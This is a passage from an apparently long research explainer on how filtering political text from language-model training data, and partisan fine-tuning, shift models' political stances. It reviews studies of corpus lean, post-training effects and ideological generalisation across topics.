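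Political opinions are also hard to measure in base models. Filtering changes the pretraining data, so its effects should be most directly visible in the base model. But a base model given a quiz statement may continue with another quiz statement or an argument between two invented people, so its answers are often inconsistent. Researchers can instead measure the probabilities of "agree" and "disagree", as in OpinionQA, but these also depend on the wording. Post-training the model first makes its answers easier to score, but may hide or alter the filter's effects.

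### Measures that could detect substitution

A single left-right score can fall by the same amount whether a model has moved towards a neighbouring source or towards the political centre. In the earlier worked example, the average stance fell from +0.32 to +0.08 when the milder forum, B, took over all of the harsh forum's share. The average could fall just as far if a model became more cautious on every question.

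Measuring each issue separately can distinguish the two cases. The table splits the stance into three statements, each scored from −1 (full disagreement) to +1 (full agreement). The numbers are again invented. The harsh forum's members agree with all three (+1, +1 and +0.7) and the newspapers disagree with all three (−1, −0.6 and −0.2), so each source's average is the same as before. The last column shows the average distance between each model's stances and forum B's.

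| | Expel immigrants en masse | Lower the yearly quota | Immigration raises rents | Average stance | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum B's own posts | −0.60 | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Unfiltered model | −0.06 | +0.51 | +0.52 | +0.32 | 0.34 |
| Model that moved towards B | −0.70 | +0.39 | +0.56 | +0.08 | 0.22 |
| Model that moved to the centre | −0.01 | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.08 | 0.61 |

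Both changed models have the same average, but only one has moved closer to forum B. Its answers firmly reject expulsions and still blame immigration for high rents, while the other's answers are noncommittal on all three statements. To use this method, researchers must score the sources on the same statements as the models and include statements on which the neighbouring source differs from both the removed source and the centre. General quizzes contain few such statements. The Swedish test comes closer because it recorded a position on each of 107 issues, so it could show that Grok's differences were concentrated in three areas.

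Another measure is the probability that a model assigns to text from each source. Researchers keep some posts and articles out of all the training data, then check how well each trained model predicts them. This works on base models because they don't have to answer questions. But the raw figures could mislead, because the harsh forum's posts also teach a model vocabulary that forum B uses. Removing those posts might make the model worse at predicting B's posts even as its opinions move towards B's.

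Comparing two sources within the same model reduces this problem. Researchers could give a model the opening of a post about immigration and measure how likely it is to continue with an argument typical of forum B rather than one typical of the newspapers. In the worked example, the odds of text from B rather than the newspapers start at 1.5 to 1. They stay there if the harsh forum's share spreads in proportion, and rise to about 3.2 to 1 if B takes all of it. So if a model's continuations roughly follow the shares, rising odds would suggest that B gained more than the proportional rule predicts. The two continuations should match in length and tone, since a model may otherwise assign a higher probability to one for reasons unrelated to its argument.

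Researchers can also have a model imitate named communities. They might ask it to write as a member of the harsh forum, as a member of forum B, and as an opponent of immigration with no forum named. Judges would then match the results to real posts without knowing which prompt produced them. If the general opponent sounds like a member of forum B only after filtering, that points to substitution. If the imitation of the harsh forum becomes vague, the model has probably lost knowledge instead.

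Anthropic's guidelines for Claude include a similar standard, the "Ideological Turing Test", which a model passes by describing each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. Even-handedness scores do not fully test this. Whenever a user asks for the case against immigration, a filtered model could write a detailed, well-supported essay about rents, and it could get full marks if its essay for the other side were equally good. Supporters of mass expulsion would not recognise the essay about rents as their case, so the judges would need to include them or people who know their writing well.

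### Why one pair of models is not enough

Two models trained on the same corpus can differ because developers randomize the starting parameters and the order of the training text. Sampling adds more variation when the models answer questions. Anthropic warns that its results may vary between evaluations by more than the reported confidence intervals, since each run produces new responses.

The midterm study of ChatGPT accounts allowed for this by having participants ask each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project used the difference between the two memory-off answers to measure ordinary variation. The difference between memory-on and memory-off answers was only about 0.1 points larger than this on a seven-point scale of partisan slant. Without the repeated answers, the researchers could not have distinguished such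 a small effect from chance.

A removal experiment needs the same kind of baseline for variation between training runs. Suppose models trained on identical text vary in stance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one filtered and one unfiltered model would then have a standard deviation of about 0.07 by chance, so a measured shift of 0.08 would be very weak evidence that filtering had an effect. With five models of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to about 0.03, and the same shift becomes fairly convincing. Asking each model more questions would make the estimate for that model more precise, but it would not show how much another training run would differ.

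Kamal and colleagues repeated one kind of training, fine-tuning three copies of each model on the same dataset of scientific summaries with different random seeds, and the scores did not differ significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but pretraining from scratch leaves more room for chance, because the copies of each model started from the same parameters and fine-tuning changed only some of them. Their results with neutral data are also a reason to add a third group of models, trained after removing an equal amount of text unrelated to politics. If those models' scores shift as much as the filtered models' scores, the political content of the removed text is probably not the cause.

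## How closely do a model's opinions follow its training data?

On broad policy issues, open models tend to lean the same way as their training text. Most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models with existing corpora, which cannot show that the text caused the opinions. A few experiments have changed the text by adding or swapping it rather than removing it. Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's lean comes from pretraining and how much from post-training.

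### The political content of open corpora

The most detailed comparison is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Tanise Ceron and colleagues. The current version covers Olmo 3 and two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The researchers chose models whose corpora do not overlap, so that shared data could not explain any political lean the models had in common.

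They drew random samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, based on its vocabulary, the positions it supports and the sides of an issue it omits. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left-leaning or right-leaning, the document counted as political. If the models gave opposite political labels, one model's label was used.

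| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
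| Example dialogues | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Every dataset contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, although about 95 percent of the pretraining text is neutral. The true imbalance may be larger, because when the researchers tested their method on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

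Another check, which depends less on the labelling models, was to count documents from 94 heavily visited American news sites. In three of the corpora, between 80 and 86 percent of the matching documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) lean left, so this result partly reflects the makeup of the list.

The two sides also write about somewhat different subjects. Left-leaning documents had more coverage of minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones had more on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A filter that removed right-leaning text would therefore cut some topics more than others. It might remove much of the corpus's text on gun ownership but very little on housing.

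### Comparing documents with opinions

To compare the corpora with the models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policies. They used another language model to find documents that support or oppose each policy, then calculated a stance between −1 and +1:

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 234 documents supported restrictive migration policy and 280 opposed it, giving a stance of −0.09. To measure the models' stances, the researchers collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varying the wording and the instructions. They then calculated the correlation between each corpus's eight stances and the model's. Correlation measures how consistently two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1.

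The average correlation was 0.88. Five of the seven comparisons behind that average involve versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. Each correlation is also based on only eight issues, so the estimates are very uncertain. For Falcon 2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98.

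The choice of policies makes a high correlation easier to reach. Four of the eight are left-leaning, such as expanded social welfare, and four are right-leaning, such as restrictive migration. If a corpus and a model both lean left on everything, both will score mostly positive on the first four and negative on the others, even if the model's views are no stronger on the issues where the text is most one-sided. A hypothetical model that scored +1 on every left-leaning policy and −1 on every right-leaning one would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's.

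The study by Ceron and colleagues is good evidence that the models and their corpora share a leftward lean, but weaker evidence that models follow their data issue by issue. One sign that they might is that most of the datasets take only a weak stance on law and order, and so do most of the models. Ceron and colleagues describe the correlations as associative, since a third factor could influence both sets of scores and nobody changed the data to see whether the models' opinions would change.

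Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used narrower questions in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* They asked eight models about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, they searched five open corpora for relevant documents and had a language model rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. Only two of the models, both early versions of Olmo, had training data that exactly matched one of these corpora. Those two models' answers correlated with that corpus at 0.63 and 0.57, so differences in the text accounted for about a third to two fifths of the variation in the answers.

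Those figures are well below 0.92, the result for the Olmo 3 base model on broad issues. Narrow questions may expose differences that broad ones average out, but they also make the corpus harder to measure, and for some cases the search found fewer than 60 usable documents.

Xu and colleagues also compared the models' answers with surveys of Americans and mostly found no significant correlation. But GPT-4o's answers matched three of the open corpora significantly better than they matched the views of the public, Democrats or Republicans, although OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data. This is probably because large web corpora resemble one another. A model's agreement with a corpus therefore does not show that the model learned its opinions from that corpus, let alone from one source within it.

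Estimates of a corpus's lean also depend on the method. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) analyses C4, a web corpus used to train models such as T5 and PaLM, by having language models adopt different personas and label text on 15 topics. It reports strong progressive leanings on social topics such as gender equality and abortion rights, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. Ceron and colleagues found almost three times as many documents opposing free-market policies as supporting them in another corpus, RefinedWeb. The corpora may differ, or the researchers may have defined economic policy differently. The C4 study also concludes, from correlation tests and fine-tuning, that a corpus's lean can carry over into a model's answers.

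### What similar corpora imply for filtering

The four pretraining corpora in Ceron and colleagues' study are politically very similar, although their developers curated them differently. Across the eight policies, the average correlation between pairs of corpora was 0.96. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which the researchers call the least curated, differed significantly from both Olmo corpora in the strength of their stances on foreign and economic policy, but not in direction.

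General-purpose filters can delete a lot of text without changing its political balance, as long as they remove similar proportions of each side's text. A filter aimed at one side's text would change the balance, so these results do not show that filtering in general has little political effect. The researchers also did not compare a single corpus before and after filtering, so differences in what each developer collected could have hidden differences in what they removed.

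The correlation can also be high when a filter is very partisan. The table below uses the published document counts for RefinedWeb. The last column shows the calculated effect of deleting half of the right-leaning documents on every issue.

| Policy | Supporting | Opposing | Stance | Stance after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 | 217 | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Liberal society (civil rights and equality) | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 | +0.73 |
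| Expanded social welfare | 658 | 310 | +0.36 | +0.62 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | +0.21 | +0.51 |
| Restrictive migration | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | −0.41 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | −0.66 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.71 |

The correlation between the two columns of stances is 0.97, higher than the average between the real corpora. No stance changes direction, because this corpus already leans left on every issue. The largest changes are on migration, law and order, and foreign policy, where the two sides were closest to equal. On migration, the documents go from nearly balanced to more than twice as many opposing restriction as supporting it.

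The strength of a stance therefore measures a filter's effects better than the direction does. These counts still miss part of the substitution effect because they record which side each document supports, but not whether the remaining supporters of restriction want mass expulsions or lower quotas.

### Experiments that add partisan text

To show causation, researchers have to change the training text. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) with two models that were already old, RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They continued pretraining each model on six corpora of similar size, which covered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and Reddit. They first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful posts, so that they could test whether respectable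 text could also shift a model's politics.

Training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit text moved its social score on the Political Compass from 2.97, on the authoritarian side, to −3.03, on the libertarian side. This widely cited shift was unusually large. On the quiz's 20-point scale, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and news text moved it by 0.64. News text had more effect on the economic score, moving it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to either extreme. Kamal and colleagues later found that even neutral text can shift scores on this quiz, so the smaller movements are weak evidence of a political effect.

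Feng and colleagues also divided their corpora at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump first became president. Models trained on the later text mostly ended up further from the centre. However, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit text from after that date than on right-leaning Reddit text from before it. GPT-2 gave a similar result with right-leaning news. The researchers suggest that the models picked up anti-establishment views about the economy from right-wing communities.

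That result comes from comparing two partisan versions of RoBERTa, so it does not show that the later text moved the original model left. Still, it suggests that treating "right-leaning" as a single property of a source could be misleading. If a right-wing forum is hostile to big business, deleting it could move a model to the left on immigration and to the right on corporate regulation.

Feng and colleagues then trained their partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy changed little, but the errors fell on different groups. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9, while the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against White people, the right-leaning Reddit version scored highest, at 86.9, and the left-leaning Reddit version scored lowest, at 85.1. The pattern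 was not perfectly consistent, since on hate speech against men the right-leaning news version scored highest and the right-leaning Reddit version lowest.

When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite. Combining the partisan versions worked better than any one alone. Toxicity filters are often classifiers of this kind, so these differences of a few points matter for filtering. A filter built on a politically slanted model may remove more of one side's text from the next training corpus.

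### Why adding text does not show the effect of removing it

If a model trained without the harsh immigration forum is then trained only on that forum's posts, it should move towards the forum's average stance of +0.9, and will probably get closer the longer the training continues. In the earlier worked example, removing the forum from a mixed corpus lowers the average stance from +0.32 to −0.06. The effect of removal depends on the forum's share of the text on immigration and on the remaining sources, whereas an experimenter who adds text decides how much to add. Text that a model sees last, in one block, may also have more influence than the same text scattered through pretraining.

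The effects of adding and removing text differ even more when sources overlap. If two forums make the same arguments, adding either one to the training data of a model that has seen neither could change its opinions considerably, but removing one from a corpus that contains both might change them very little, because the other still supplies the arguments. In that case, an experiment that adds text would greatly overstate the effect of filtering it out.

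Feng and colleagues showed that partisan text can influence a model, which is a precondition for substitution. The main limitation is that their experiment added text rather than removing it, so it cannot show which remaining source would gain influence after a removal. The same limitation applies to experiments that add Chinese state media through continued pretraining.

### Swapping one encyclopedia for another

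*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, by Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, comes closer because its comparison of Wikipedia and Grokipedia holds the subjects fixed. The researchers found 52,304 political articles that appear in both encyclopedias and trained separate copies of the same models on each encyclopedia's versions. The two training sets therefore covered the same people and policies but gave different accounts of them. If the researchers had only added Grokipedia articles, any change might have come from new subjects.

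They then had the models debate simulated users about the 62 statements of the Political Compass. Users of every political orientation argued both for and against each statement, which separated the user's politics from the position they defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because it expands the state. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a model accepted left-wing users' arguments than right-wing users' arguments, after statistical adjustment.

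| Model | Original | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

Neither of the Grokipedia figures differs significantly from zero, so Grokipedia training removed left-wing users' advantage without clearly reversing it. Wikipedia training also narrowed the gap, which suggests that some of the change came from further training on encyclopedia articles of any kind. The difference between the Grokipedia and Wikipedia results, 14.4 points for the smaller model and 8.5 for the larger one, is therefore the better estimate of the source's effect.

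These are large effects from a modest amount of text, about 165 million tokens for the smaller model. They support one assumption behind the substitution effect, that a model's politics depend on who writes about a subject as well as how much is written about it. But the two encyclopedias may also differ in style, and a model might respond to that as well as to their politics.

The experiment does not test whether the models' own opinions changed. Elbouanani and colleagues recorded each model's answer before the debates, but they compared the encyclopedias only by how often the model accepted users' arguments. They also used the same random seed for all their runs, and their confidence intervals reflect variation between statements, so the results do not show how much the gap would vary if they repeated the training.

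### How much of the lean comes from post-training?

If post-training creates most of an assistant's lean, filtering the pretraining corpus will do little to change it. Bladon and Bent (2026) make this case about attitudes towards countries in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They gave short disputes between two countries to the base and post-trained versions of seven open models from different developers. In one dispute, a country shoots down another's military aircraft after it crosses the border. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably.

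The scores are in log-odds, where 0 means no preference. The base version of Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba trained mainly on Chinese text, scored −0.15 for China, which was not significantly different from neutral. The post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. If Chinese pretraining text were enough to make a model favour China, the Qwen base model should have favoured it too.

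The evidence for the general claim is weaker than the evidence from Qwen. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training. Bladon and Bent set aside one base model that already had strong preferences, because they suspected its developer had included instruction data in its training. The six they call near-neutral include one with a score of −0.73, or odds of about 2 to 1 against China. All seven base models were somewhat more favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese, which could reflect the Chinese text in their corpora or the style of the translations. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences their test does not bring out.

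In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". Given the name of a conservative think tank or a civil liberties group, it wrote in that organisation's voice. The post-trained model answered the political prompts with descriptions or lists of arguments. A test that averages a base model's answers could make it look neutral even though it has learned a lot of partisan text.

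Tam also measured partisanship in the models' internal activity, using a pattern that distinguishes tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across the 84 prompts, scores spanned a range of 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 after post-training. The base model's scores are rough, because Tam identified the pattern in the post-trained model. Tam concludes that post-training suppresses partisan material without deleting it. Tam also suggests that the left lean in many earlier studies may come from tests that force a model to choose, since the post-trained Llama gave balanced answers when it could write freely.

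Ceron and colleagues' results suggest a larger role for pretraining. On the policy issues they tested, the Olmo 3 base model already leans in the same direction as the finished assistant, though less strongly. The base model's correlation with its pretraining data is 0.92, and post-training raises the correlation between data and model only to 0.96. However, this evidence comes from one family of models, and base models answer such questions inconsistently.

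Developers also select the text used in post-training. In Olmo 3's example dialogues, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one, and the stances are significantly stronger than in pretraining text on five of the eight policies. Part of this may come from safety training. One common topic in the dialogues includes the keywords "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful", so the labelling models may be counting some polite refusals as left-leaning.

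*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through post-training and found that training on example dialogues set them quickly, while later training on preferences changed them little. Two dialogue datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, gave the same base model different stances. Xu and colleagues, however, found no significant correlation between Olmo's answers on the Supreme Court cases and its post-training data. That is weak evidence against an effect, because they found relevant dialogues for only 15 of the 32 cases and relevant preference data for only ten.

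These findings are consistent if pretraining supplies the political views a model can express, and post-training largely determines which it expresses by default. Filtering the pretraining corpus might then barely change an assistant's answer when a user asks for its own view on immigration. It should matter more when a user asks for the strongest case against immigration or what a restrictionist believes, because the assistant then has to draw on what it learned about that side during pretraining. The country disputes in Bladon and Bent's test do not measure this. Tam also warns that a model which picks up a user's party loyalties may start producing partisan text again, so filtering could affect conversations with committed partisans even if its effect doesn't show in the assistant's default answers.

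## Why do models form opinions on subjects missing from their training data?

A language model learns which opinions, styles and loyalties tend to occur together in people's writing. If its training data lacks a community's views on one subject, the model can infer them from that community's views on others. Suppose a developer deletes everything the members of a forum wrote about immigration. The model may still infer their views on it from their posts about crime, taxes and religion.

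### How a model fills a gap

Next-word prediction trains models to infer things about a post's author, because this information helps them predict the rest of the post. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models reliably identified people's political alignment even from discussions that were not explicitly political.

In a hypothetical corpus, half the writers want lower taxes. Of these, 80 percent also want less immigration, compared with 30 percent of the other writers. If a model has no information about a writer, its best estimate of the chance that the writer wants less immigration is 55 percent. Once the writer calls for a tax cut, the estimate rises to 80 percent. Training a model to argue for tax cuts could therefore shift its answers about immigration as well, even if the new training data never mentions immigration.

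*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could recover a fact that a developer had censored from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five hidden ones with code names such as "City 50337" (Paris). Each hidden city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the well-known cities it was paired with, and no document named it. The model could still identify the hidden cities, their countries and their typical foods more often than chance, but it did so unreliably, and smaller models were especially unreliable.

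GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to link the code name to that information. The political experiments have the same limitation, because they leave a subject out of a short extra round of training when the model has already been trained on text about it.

### Clues from style and sport

Models may infer political opinions from writing style alone. In one experiment, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, in the style of Donald Trump's posts. A labelling model rated almost all of them politically neutral, and rated more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on these excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers across ten runs of the Political Compass. When half the excerpts kept their original wording, the shift was smaller but did not disappear.

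Kamal and colleagues found that even neutral text often moves a model's social score on this quiz, so a shift alone would be weak evidence that the Trump-like style was responsible. The shift was smaller with less Trump-like text, which makes that explanation more likely, although the researcher tried only two proportions.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested a clue with less political content. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 examples to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another on 98 examples to name teams from coastal states. Each example was a question about the model's favourite team and an answer naming one. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and preregistered nine political questions to test this.

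Both models' answers usually changed in similar ways, with no clear tilt to either side, which did not match the stereotype. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, and both also supported abortion. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, while both fine-tuned models occasionally gave 1. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a score of 1, it sometimes replied that the score should have been 9.

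Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to state opinions, or may have become less coherent. Without the coastal model as a control, the Southern model's occasional hostility to gay marriage would have looked like evidence that it had inferred a conservative identity from football teams.

### Ideological generalisation

Text with more political content has produced clearer results. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on about 1,000 partisan answers about a single topic. They first removed questions that also touched on the other topics in the study. Training on right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 strongly right-leaning on science.

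Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found a similar effect with much drier text in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They had Claude write left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to 200 technical economics questions, and barred it from mentioning parties or politicians or using partisan vocabulary. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. They call the spread of a political slant to other subjects "ideological generalisation" and measure it in two ways.

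Breadth is the range of subjects absent from the training data on which a model's answers shift significantly. A grading model scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average score before. Amplification is the extra shift that fine-tuning causes compared with prompting:

amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from prompting

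To measure the second term, the researchers put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics.

On subjects other than economics, the right-leaning answers moved the model an average of 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning ones moved it 0.17 to the left. The affected subjects included criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious barely changed.

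On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, the five right-leaning examples never moved the model more than 0.08 to the right, and sometimes moved it left, so nearly all of the rightward shift on those subjects was amplification. The left-leaning examples produced shifts of 0.13 to 0.19 on most subjects without any fine-tuning.

The researchers also used tests that do not rely on a grading model. The OpinionQA column below shows how much closer a model's answers are to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. On the Political Compass, negative scores are left-wing and libertarian.

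| Version of GPT-4.1 | OpinionQA | Political Compass, economic | Political Compass, social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.047 | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.072 | −10.00 | −9.49 |
| Balanced economics | +0.034 | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | +0.008 | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Left-leaning music | +0.076 | −9.63 | −8.82 |
| Right-leaning music | −0.058 | +3.38 | +6.10 |

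The balanced answers also moved the model to the right, and on the Political Compass they moved it slightly further than the right-leaning answers did. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 3, a smaller open model, where the balanced version moved 0.060 to the right and the right-leaning version moved 0.039. Comparing the right-leaning version with the original model can therefore exaggerate the effect of right-leaning content. The gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning versions is a safer measure, and it is in the expected direction on every test in the table.

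The largest effects came from training on 100 short answers about musical taste. The right-leaning version of the answers preferred country music, and the left-leaning version preferred pop, indie and hip-hop. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat voting quiz, the model trained on the right-leaning version scored 89 percent agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament, compared with 24 percent for the original model.

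Music may have worked where sport did not because the music answers included reasons. One recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which expresses a conservative attitude as well as a musical taste, whereas Terry's answers contained only team names. The two studies also used different models and training settings.

Another music dataset suggests that the models infer a type of person rather than a position on a left-right scale. Its answers were those of a snobbish admirer of classical music. The model trained on them gave some hostile answers about transgender people but moved left on the environment, a mix that might fit an elderly professor better than a party platform.

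Claude wrote all these answers, but the effect doesn't depend on synthetic text. The researchers also trained models on questions and answers that think tanks had published, 147 from the right and 92 from the left. These moved GPT-4.1 by 0.07 to the right and 0.11 to the left. This is a weaker test of whether opinions spread to subjects missing from the training data, because the texts were openly political and covered some of the tested subjects.

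Models may form opinions on subjects missing from their training data partly because they use some of the same components for many political subjects. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four open models on each of six topics. They looked for neurons, the small computing units inside a model, whose activity differed between the two versions. Some neurons differed on every topic. Copying the activity of these general neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected that topic. But preventing the general neurons from changing during fine-tuning reduced the spread of political leanings from one topic to others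 by only about 20 percent, so most of the spread must have another cause.

### Withholding a whole political domain

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of what happens when a subject is missing from training data in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They studied what would happen if Democrats and Republicans chose different chatbots and each company trained its model on feedback from its own users. In the group's earlier experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants were paid for accurate answers.

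The simulated feedback was based on survey data from OpinionQA. For each of 500 questions on which the parties differ strongly, a model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users then each marked the answer most popular with their own party as better and the least popular as worse. One copy of the model was trained on feedback from a group of users that was 90 percent Democratic, and another on feedback from a group that was 90 percent Republican. The training made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

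The researchers compared the two copies in two ways. Choice divergence is the percentage of test questions on which they choose different answers. The directional gap measures whether those differences follow party lines. It gives each answer a margin, which is the share of Democrats who chose it in the survey minus the share of Republicans who did:

directional gap = margin of the Democratic copy's answer − margin of the Republican copy's answer

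Suppose the Democratic copy picks an answer that 60 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans chose, and the Republican copy picks one that 20 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans chose. The margins are +0.35 and −0.30, so the gap on that question is 0.65. The researchers averaged the gap over all test questions.

When training covered every domain, the two copies gave different answers to 40.9 percent of new questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. The average gap followed party lines in all five training runs for each model.

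To test whether the effect extended to subjects absent from the feedback, the researchers sorted the questions into four domains: foreign policy; economics and welfare; media, government and democracy; and immigration, culture and identity. They trained both copies on 500 questions from three of the domains and tested them only on the fourth. They did this for each domain in turn, with five training runs and two prompt formats.

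Qwen's two copies still chose different answers on 39.8 percent of the questions in the missing domain with one prompt format and 33.7 percent with the other. The directional gap was positive in every run. With one format, it was about two thirds as large as when training had covered all four domains, and with the other it was more than four fifths as large. Most of Qwen's partisan shift therefore appeared even on subjects the feedback had not covered.

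The effect was weaker in Mistral and GPT-OSS than in Qwen. Mistral's copies differed consistently along party lines mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies also differed, but the political direction of the differences varied with domain and prompt format. Qwen was by far the smallest of the three, so its result may not hold for larger models.

Choice divergence also includes some chance variation. The researchers did not train two copies on the same feedback, so the amount is unknown. Chance affects the directional gap less, since random differences should favour neither party on average. Some domains had few test questions. Foreign policy had eight, so a single changed answer moved its divergence by 12.5 percentage points and the average across the four domains by about three.

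The missing domain was not completely isolated either. The researchers used keywords to assign each question to one domain, and questions about guns and climate stayed in the training pool throughout. A copy tested on immigration could have picked up its party's outlook from questions about guns. A real filter would also leave many related subjects in place.

The experiment deliberately used a strong signal. With gentler training on all the domains, Qwen's copies differed on only 3.1 percent of new questions. Two thirds or more of the gap carried over in one model, but that fraction measures how much the effect spread, and the effect itself could be much smaller in practice.

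### Attitudes towards the sources themselves

Models also learn attitudes towards outlets, which may affect whose text they rely on. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and where preferences were strong, models ranked the outlets similarly.

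The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents articles from the left, centre and right on the same story. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models often chose right-leaning articles labelled with the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes strengthened it.

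Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name occurred with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining corpora, and found that the counts did not explain the models' rankings of the outlets. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. The favoured outlets may still appear more often alongside praise for their journalism, because the counts cover a single phrase and do not distinguish praise from criticism. Post-training also matters, since two models built on the same Llama base model had markedly different preferences.

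If a filter removes an outlet's pages, other people's descriptions of the outlet remain in the training data, so the model may keep its attitude towards the outlet. An outlet's reputation could also affect its diversion share, so that a trusted newspaper gains more influence when another outlet is removed than its amount of text would predict. That is speculative, because the experiment measured which articles models select, not whose opinions they adopt.

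### Does ordinary text dilute the effect?

Most of these experiments train a model on narrow data alone, whereas a developer would normally mix such data with a lot of other text. Several researchers have tested the effect of adding other text.

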